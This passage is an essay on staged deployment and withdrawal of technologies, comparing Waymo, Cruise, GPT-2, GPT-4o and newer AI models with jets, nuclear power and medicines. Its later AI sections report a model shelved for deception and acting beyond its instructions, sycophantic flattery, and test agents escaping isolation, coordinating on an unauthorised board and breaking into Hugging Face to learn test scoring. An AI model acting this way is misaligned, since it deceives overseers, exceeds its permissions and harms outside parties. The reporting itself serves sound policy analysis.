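### Waymo's safety record

Injuries are common enough to compare, and Waymo's latest figures, through June 2026, show far fewer of them than with human drivers. Its researchers compared its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on city streets in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They took the human figures from police records and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so the researchers raised the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. They counted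 crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

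Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, probably because other drivers still run into the back of Waymo cars. The figure for serious injuries is based on just three crashes, but the reduction is probably between about 85% and 99% even allowing for chance.

Waymo's own staff did this research, which is a reason for caution. They have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including a study of 56.7 million miles that found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Companies must report such crashes to the federal government, and Waymo publishes its data, so outsiders can check the calculations.

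The journalist Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. None of the cities in the study gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars, so the study shows only that Waymo is safer than existing traffic. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. A separate study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent car models.

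The evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries on city streets is strong. But the study leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so it doesn't include cases where a car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over to the kerb and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

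Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some of Cruise's meetings with officials. Cruise's employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

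The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

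Cruise had a software fix within weeks, but it had lost the regulators' trust by hiding the worst part of the accident. California's permit system depends on companies reporting their failures accurately, because they hold the recordings and understand the software. The DMV quickly found out what Cruise had hidden, partly because the crash happened on a city street and left an injured person and witnesses.

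### Correcting a whole fleet at once

A recall in the United States is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. Owners of ordinary cars usually have to take them to a garage for repair, and many never do. Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet, sometimes before it files the notice. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars because they might hit gates and chains, but it had installed the correction months earlier, so the control cost, in Collingridge's terms, was very low.

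Control that is easy to exercise may still fail to fix the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo said it had finished installing the new software on 17 November. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and in November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

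Waymo's move onto freeways went wrong more visibly. The company had tested there for years before offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

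On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states as well. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo has returned to the first step on California's freeways, where it can still test with a specialist in the car.

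The following week Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

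Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and the DMV acted within a week without restricting Waymo's service on city streets. This is how staged deployment is supposed to work. But the DMV said that earlier corrective measures had failed to keep the cars out of construction zones, and no one could have foreseen the problem from Waymo's safety figures because they left out freeways.

Shared software also creates a risk of common-cause failure. If one human driver misreads roadworks, other drivers may still read them correctly, but if one Waymo misreads them, every Waymo running the same software is likely to do the same. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections across the city because so many traffic lights had gone dark at once. A faulty update could also reach thousands of cars overnight, although a company can reduce that risk by updating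 a few cars first.

### What comes from the car

California could insist on permits because self-driving cars need public roads. A company can't run a taxi service in secret, and police can easily stop a car that has no permit. Accidents are local, as they are with jets, and the company can take its other cars off the road after a crash. People can also see many of the failures, as the driver who filmed the Waymo on the freeway did. All three conditions come from the vehicle and would hold even if a simple machine without AI were driving it.

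The technology also spread slowly because Waymo has to buy, equip and maintain each car. Seventeen years after Google began the project, Waymo had fewer than 5,000 cars. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI spreads slowly, use self-driving cars as an example, but some of that slowness comes from the hardware, since the software itself is easy to copy.

Tesla has spread the same kind of AI without going through these stages. It sells software that steers and brakes while the car's owner supervises. California treats the owner as the driver, so Tesla needs no self-driving permit to sell the software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. The recall covered roughly two thousand times as many cars as Cruise's recall a month earlier.

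## General-purpose AI models: staged release and withdrawal

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work. Those behind the chatbot ChatGPT, for example, write essays, correct software and answer medical questions. No American regulator issues permits for these models the way California does for driverless cars. The company that trains a model decides whether to release it, to whom and in what order. Companies have released several of these models in stages and have occasionally withdrawn one.

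A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the file and lets customers use the model over the internet can change the model for everyone at once or switch it off, but once it publishes the file, it can't change or switch off the copies that others have downloaded.

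### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue an opening sentence for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it published only a small version at first and released larger ones over the next nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published or reported at that step |
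|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the full model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the larger models' writing, and a first attempt at detecting it |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more convincing than the August version's; no strong evidence of misuse |

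In August OpenAI said that it planned to release the largest version of GPT-2 within a few months, but that misuse or a research partner's findings could change the plan. This made the release a genuine staged deployment. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the one about half its size, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it.

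Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, deliberately looked for harm by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. This showed that misuse was possible, but finding out whether anybody was misusing the model was much harder, because propaganda leaves no physical evidence for investigators to collect. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output. Suppose it also mistook 5% of human writing for GPT-2's, and that GPT-2 had written one article in every hundred. Among 10,000 articles, the detector would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that GPT-2 wrote and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over nine months was therefore only mildly reassuring.

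Other developers also limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them held back too, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But by November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, partly to give later developers a full example.

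### Learning by releasing

OpenAI later adopted this practice as policy and called it iterative deployment. The company releases a model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, gives the reasons. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI wanted experience with weaker models before anyone built one so powerful that people would have only one chance to get it right. Gradual change would also give governments time to regulate and let people decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". This is almost the whole argument for staged deployment, including its premise that the first harms will be survivable.

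OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, contrasts two views of how AI will develop. In the first, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, so developers can learn little about it from today's models and should treat those models with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. In the second, each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, and developers learn how to make the next one safe by releasing the current one. By then OpenAI held the second view and attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the first.

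Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). According to The Decoder, he argued that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each one. The 2019 record supports him. The caution looks excessive today mainly because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, as with recombinant DNA.

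The main objection to iterative deployment is that each release also encourages competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment called for a slower schedule than the one it was following. A company that wanted society to adapt would release a model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought such releases brought dangerous AI closer and left less time to learn how to control it.

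He also offered a defence that OpenAI might make. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can use that lead to pause now and study models that cannot do much harm, or save it and pause later to study dangerous ones. Two years of research on dangerous models would be more useful, so they should keep going for now. Alexander doubted that anybody could hold such a lead, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had produced comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. He also doubted that a company would stop when the time came.

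Fortune (2025) reports criticism of a clause in OpenAI's written rules that allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The least careful developer could therefore lower the standard for a more careful one.

### Limited access in 2026

By 2026 some models were so good at finding security flaws in software that their developers restricted who could use them. On 7 April Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and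 wanted defenders to start repairing flaws before then.

One of the flaws was sixteen years old and sat in FFmpeg, a program that many applications use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length would put the chance that a random input exposes the flaw below

3/5,000,000 = 0.6 per million.

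But Mythos Preview could analyze the code to work out which inputs would break it, instead of picking them at random. A long record of safe use shows how rarely something fails by accident, though it is much weaker evidence of what will happen once somebody can search for failures.

To limit the damage from early mistakes, Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models like Mythos Preview widely available. In October it replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. As with GPT-2, the developer itself chose the stages and decided when to move to the next.

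*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June of that year the government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. This put officials in a position closer to that of California's DMV, but they were making a request, whereas the DMV can suspend a permit.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that the company placed in its "critical" category for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal safety rules, such a model needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed the release for several weeks to strengthen them. In one test, people used known tricks to get the model to help with hacking, and it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Attackers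 can keep trying, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

For this reason OpenAI supplemented refusals with separate software that monitored for misuse, and it let only approved testers use the most advanced hacking abilities. It released everything else in shorter stages than GPT-2's, which had each lasted about three months. A limited group of organisations got the model on 3 September, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

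At OpenAI, one model's good results evidently did not guarantee the next one's. The company called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning roughly that it was the best at doing what people intended and respecting their restrictions. Later the same month, it shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that tests had found high levels of deception and that the newer model went beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

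The trait that made GPT-6.1 Astra dangerous was similar to the one that would have attracted customers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that observers expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

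This is good evidence that a developer can stop a model before the public depends on it, even with a launch date set, but it is a fairly mild test. OpenAI went without a new flagship for weeks rather than years, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). The company also made the decision itself. Under its rules, an internal safety group advises on releases, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject the advice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, though the company remains free to relax them.

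### Taking back GPT-4o

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

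Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's second, longer explanation to the post-mortem of a system outage. The update had passed the company's tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users had also gone well. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and released the update. The trial had missed the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model's replies, and people often like flattery. With wider use, the fault became obvious within days because users posted examples online.

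In Collingridge's terms, releasing the update was a correctable decision with a very low control cost. But restoring the old version did not undo whatever people had done on the model's advice that weekend, which was harder to correct.

OpenAI had more trouble when it tried to remove GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others said they had lost a companion whose warmth the new model lacked. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

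The company had removed the model to simplify its product, not as a safety measure. But users were objecting to the loss of the model, so the protest would probably have been much the same if the reason had been safety. GPT-4o had been available for only fifteen months. Removing it was still technically easy, but enough people had become attached to it to make removal difficult for the company. Engineers could not have found this form of entrenchment by examining the software.

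OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and some protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had waited six months while most users moved to newer models. Such a delay does little harm when a company is simply retiring an old product, but it would have meant another six months of harm if GPT-4o had been dangerous.

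### Weights that nobody can recall

None of these remedies works for a model with open weights, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters. Anyone can copy them, run the model on their own computers and train it further. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make people switch to it.

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in four steps, none of which it could reverse. If the August version had proved harmful, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but it could not have recovered the copies people had already downloaded. Altman made the same point in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder notes that outside companies would be able to run the model on their own equipment and offer it to customers. OpenAI released the model that August.

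A developer can still stage an open release by running the model on its own computers first. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during those twelve days. That was long enough to notice a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but probably not one that takes months of use to appear.

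Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Without the removal the new model would have gained 57.5 points, so Moonshot gave up

9.5/57.5 ≈ 17%

of the improvement. This precaution has an advantage over refusals, which people with the weights can often train away, because a model that never learned something cannot be talked into revealing it. But people with the weights can also teach the model what Moonshot left out, much as the Middlebury researchers taught GPT-2 to write propaganda. And at 81% the published model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

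Open models also limit how long anyone can keep an ability restricted. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by some months. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say the gap between the most advanced abilities and publicly available ones is "at most a few months, not years".

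They conclude that restricting access can help in the short run, but that society should use the time gained to build resilience. They consider Glasswing important but insufficient, because it mainly helps organisations that already have good security staff. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies will face the same attacks with far less help. Their view of Glasswing seems right. For example, if an open model matched Mythos Preview six months after April, a partner such as Google would have had half a year to repair its software, while a rural hospital might not have started.

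Open models catch up after a lag, which also weakens the case for caution by a single developer, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, but does not remove it. A few months' head start let Anthropic's partners repair flaws before attackers had the same tool, and only the developer of the most capable model can provide that head start.

### Models at work before release

A company can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Developers run new models for weeks or months before release, to test them and to do their own research. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026. Several teams had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) now did much of that work. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful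 tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help.

Inside a company, then, a model may already have computers to use, code to change and other agents to work with. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they escaped the test's isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

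The agents were being tested and were not on sale, so no limit on customers' access would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI said in September that the safeguards on its public products would probably have stopped it. If so, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on its customers' use of its models than on its own use.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's during testing, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model connected to the internet, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

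After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a new model must now pass an alignment test before employees may use it, whereas the first checkpoint previously came before a model's sale. However, the July agents escaped during a test, and testing has to happen before employees use a model.

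The pause is evidence against Alexander's suspicion that OpenAI would never stop when the stakes rose. It also shows why it is hard for one company to stop alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public, and neither could make the other pause.

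Public authorities were much slower. Members of Congress spent August promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but by early December none of the three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). In the same month, the state took only six days to bar Waymo from its freeways, because Waymo had a permit that the DMV could restrict.

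## What the cases have in common and where they differ

We can infer little about how well people controlled a technology just from how fast it spread. The table compares the seven cases on speed and other features that affect whether people can learn from early use and act on what they learn.

| | Passenger jets | Nuclear power stations | Nuclear weapons | Genetic engineering | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Self-driving cars | General-purpose AI models |
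|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use to mass use | About 10 years | About 15 years | 14 years, to 10,000 weapons | About 10 years, to thousands of laboratories | 20 to 30 years | Not yet, 6 years after the first public driverless rides | About 3 years from ChatGPT's launch |
| Independent deployers | Hundreds of airlines | Utilities in about 30 countries | Nine governments | Few groups in 1974, thousands of laboratories by 1983 | About two dozen makers | A handful of companies | A few leading developers; anyone, if weights are open |
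| Service experience | About 100 million flight hours a year | About 20,000 reactor-years | Two bombs used in war | Millions of clones by 1983 | Over 40 years of use before the first warning | 271 million driverless miles (Waymo) | Heavy use, but often only months with each model |
| Delay before harm shows | Seconds; years for metal fatigue | Hours for a meltdown; decades for cancers | None | Unknown | Over 50 years until anyone measured it | Seconds | Days for flattery; unknown for misuse |
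| Worst accident so far | 583 deaths (Tenerife, 1977) | Chernobyl; estimates from under 200 deaths to 985,000 | No accidental nuclear explosion; the attack on Hiroshima killed 70,000 to 140,000 | None known from the early research | Damage to the whole ozone layer | One death (Tempe, 2018) | No large disaster; about 700 agents joined a break-in |
| Chokepoint | Aircraft from a few manufacturers | Enriched uranium; reactors from a few manufacturers | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Nothing physical; NIH grants in 1974 | The makers' factories | Vehicles that need public roads | Advanced chips for training; none once weights are open |
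| Substitutes | Older aircraft | Coal and gas | An ally's protection | Other experiments | Few at first, many after a deadline | Human drivers | Older models |
| Who could order a stop | National regulators | National regulators | Each government, for its own weapons | Scientists, then NIH for work it funded | Governments together, by treaty | State regulators | Usually the developer; nobody, if weights are open |

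Some entries are judgements, such as when "mass use" began. Amounts of service experience are also hard to compare, because an hour of flight and a year of running a reactor expose different numbers of people to different dangers.

### When early mistakes were useful

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why the United States had escaped disaster from toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA and damage to the atmosphere. They concluded that ordinary trial and error works well, provided that the effects of a mistake are mild enough to bear and people get understandable feedback fairly soon.

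Pesticides met these conditions better than expected. In the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that bees were dying after fruit growers began to spray. Entomologists enclosed a tree and some bees in a net and sprayed the tree as usual, and a high proportion of the bees died. By the 1890s, farm advisers were telling growers to spray only after the trees had finished blooming. People who used CFCs had no comparable warning.

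The seven cases suggest three further conditions. A new version has to resemble the old one enough for old lessons to apply, as most new jets do. Somebody must be able to order a stop without ruinous consequences. California took only six days to bar Waymo from its freeways, and passengers could still travel in other cars. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had to deal with utilities that had already paid for their reactors. The order also has to apply to everyone who uses the technology. NIH had power over most American scientists working on recombinant DNA, but OpenAI could not stop other developers from building models like GPT-2.

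People can sometimes create these conditions where they are missing. Morone and Woodhouse advise containing the damage first and then proceeding by trial and error. If feedback comes slowly, they suggest trying several options at once, which lets people learn without going slowly. The American bomb project tried several methods of enriching uranium at once because there was no time to wait for one to fail before trying the next.

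Morone and Woodhouse think the rules on recombinant DNA loosened while those on nuclear power tightened because the risks of recombinant DNA were easier to contain and test. Scientists could test their worst fears about K-12 bacteria in a secure laboratory. But a meltdown can take so many different courses that engineers could have melted several reactors on purpose and still learned little about the next meltdown.

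Each of the seven cases also breaks some simpler rule that people might draw from the others:

- CFCs spread slowly and did enormous damage, so slow introduction is not always safe. Countries then gave them up, so entrenchment is not always permanent.
- American utilities ordered large reactors far too quickly, but those reactors have harmed few members of the public, so a rushed introduction does not always end in disaster.
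- Half a century of flying earlier 737s did not make the MAX safe, so long service experience does not guarantee the safety of the next version.
- The Soviet Union built a bomb within four years of Hiroshima, so a chokepoint does not always stop a determined country.
- Scientists kept to the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA although no scarce material held them back, so a pause does not always need a physical chokepoint.
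- Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company had updated its whole fleet, so a correction that is easy to install may still not work.
- OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o in a day but brought it back when users protested, so a technology that is easy to withdraw technically may be hard to withdraw in practice.

### Testing the conditions on medicines

We can test these conditions against medicines, which regulators have long required companies to introduce in stages. If a new drug is harmful, it usually harms only the people who take it. Regulators can order it off the market, and doctors can often prescribe something else. We should therefore expect staged deployment to work well for medicines, except where feedback is poor.

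The table combines figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the University of North Carolina's *Summary of the clinical trial phases*.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Typical length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a safe dose and the common side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs that the drug works, and for more side effects |
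| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and watch for harm |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Watch for harm in ordinary use |

About 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials and 33% of those pass the second, so about 23% reach the third. Most drugs that fail therefore do so in the small early trials, before thousands of people have taken them.

They cannot reveal rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the rule of three puts the risk below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. Suppose the true risk is one in 10,000. The chance that the trial misses it completely is

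e^(−3,000/10,000) = e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74.

About three in four such trials would include no cases of liver failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company would need to enroll 30,000 people. If it sold the drug to a million people instead, about 100 would suffer liver failure.

According to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), companies typically study 1,000 to 3,000 people before applying for approval. Most of the drugs that regulators or companies later withdrew for liver damage had caused death or the need for a transplant in at most one in 10,000 patients.

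Regulators partly get around this problem by looking for a milder warning. A damaged liver leaks enzymes into the blood, but many fairly harmless drugs cause that too. The more worrying patients also have a build-up of bilirubin, the yellow pigment that a healthy liver removes. When a drug causes both and doctors can find no other explanation, about one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. Trials of dilevalol, a heart and blood pressure drug, found two such patients among about 1,000, which suggests a rate of severe injury of roughly

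2/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/5,000.

The FDA did not approve dilevalol, and a study in Portugal later found fatal liver injuries among people taking it. A trial too small to show a disaster can therefore still show its more common precursors, much as Concorde's earlier burst tyres were a warning of the Paris crash. Limited use can reveal the risk of a rare disaster if milder versions of it happen often and somebody knows which ones to count, a condition that the seven cases only hinted at.

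The thalidomide case shows a different weakness, which is that the size of a trial matters less than whether it includes the people the drug could hurt. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damaged embryos during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and more than 10,000 babies were born with shortened limbs or other severe defects. For women who took it in those weeks, the risk was probably at least one in five. At that rate, a trial that included 20 such pregnancies would have had about a 99% chance of revealing the harm, while a trial of 3,000 men would have had none.

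The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide. From 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve the drug because she thought the safety evidence was inadequate. She was worried about nerve damage, and nobody yet knew about the birth defects. Officials counted 17 affected babies in the United States, where the company had handed out samples, compared with several thousand in West Germany, which had about a third as many people. The delay protected Americans because families in other countries took the drug first. The FDA has also turned down several other drugs after European patients taking them suffered liver damage.

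A later withdrawal shows the importance of substitutes. The FDA approved troglitazone, a new kind of diabetes drug, in January 1997. It came off the market in Britain that same year because of liver failures, but it stayed on the American market until 2000, by which time doctors had reported dozens of deaths. American regulators had the power to act and knew about the harm, but they hesitated while patients had no close replacement. The main change by 2000 was that two similar drugs, which seemed safer for the liver, had become available.

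### Did going slowly cause the safety?

Flying became much safer over several decades of gradual change. According to Downer's *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles, and at that rate there would now be more than 7,000 a year. But other things changed over the same period, including how safety problems are reported. LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) describes an American system, set up in 1976, that collects thousands of anonymous safety reports a month, partly because people who admit a mistake receive immunity.

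Slow deployment can even hinder learning, since a thousand aircraft give engineers as much experience in one year as a single aircraft would in a thousand years. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* says that aircraft makers and nuclear companies both innovate gradually and rely on state support, yet only the aircraft makers have steadily reduced costs. The institute wants much smaller reactors so that factories can build more of them. Its argument concerns commercial success, but repetition also benefits safety, and Concorde's small fleet flew too little to provide that repetition.

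Fear of lawsuits might explain some of the safety, since it gives companies a reason to be careful however fast they deploy a technology. But in 1957 Congress capped the damages that an American nuclear company could face after an accident, and the industry still harmed few members of the public. Liability is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for that industry's safety.

Public fear of visible accidents probably matters more than time to learn. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that air pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused about 13,200 deaths in 2010. A full 250-seat airliner crashing every week, with no survivors, would kill about as many people in a year. No government would let crashes continue at that rate. People had used coal for far longer than they had flown, so they had plenty of time to learn, but the deaths were scattered and nobody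 could film them. Pressure did build eventually, and by 2010 tighter controls had brought annual deaths down from 23,600 in 2004.

Companies also have a commercial interest in safety, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. This incentive works best when customers can find out about a danger, but Boeing's customers did not know how much MCAS could do.

Luck also explains some of the good outcomes. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that nuclear bombs happen to need rare materials that are expensive to refine. If people could have made them from household ingredients, careful staging would hardly have helped. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the handling of recombinant DNA research as a success but concedes that scientists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky to avoid harm.

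Even under these explanations, slowness may have helped, because fear, lawsuits and incident reports all take time to work. But extra time helps only if somebody acts during it. According to Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, regulators used to have a "time buffer" because technologies changed slowly, and the spindle of the early Industrial Revolution took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. Yet Britain appointed its first factory inspectors only in 1833, about seventy years after the spinning jenny was invented, and children worked in the mills in the meantime. Thalidomide is the best evidence that delay itself prevented harm, because the drug was on sale in West Germany while Kelsey held it back in the United States.

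### Remembering the successes

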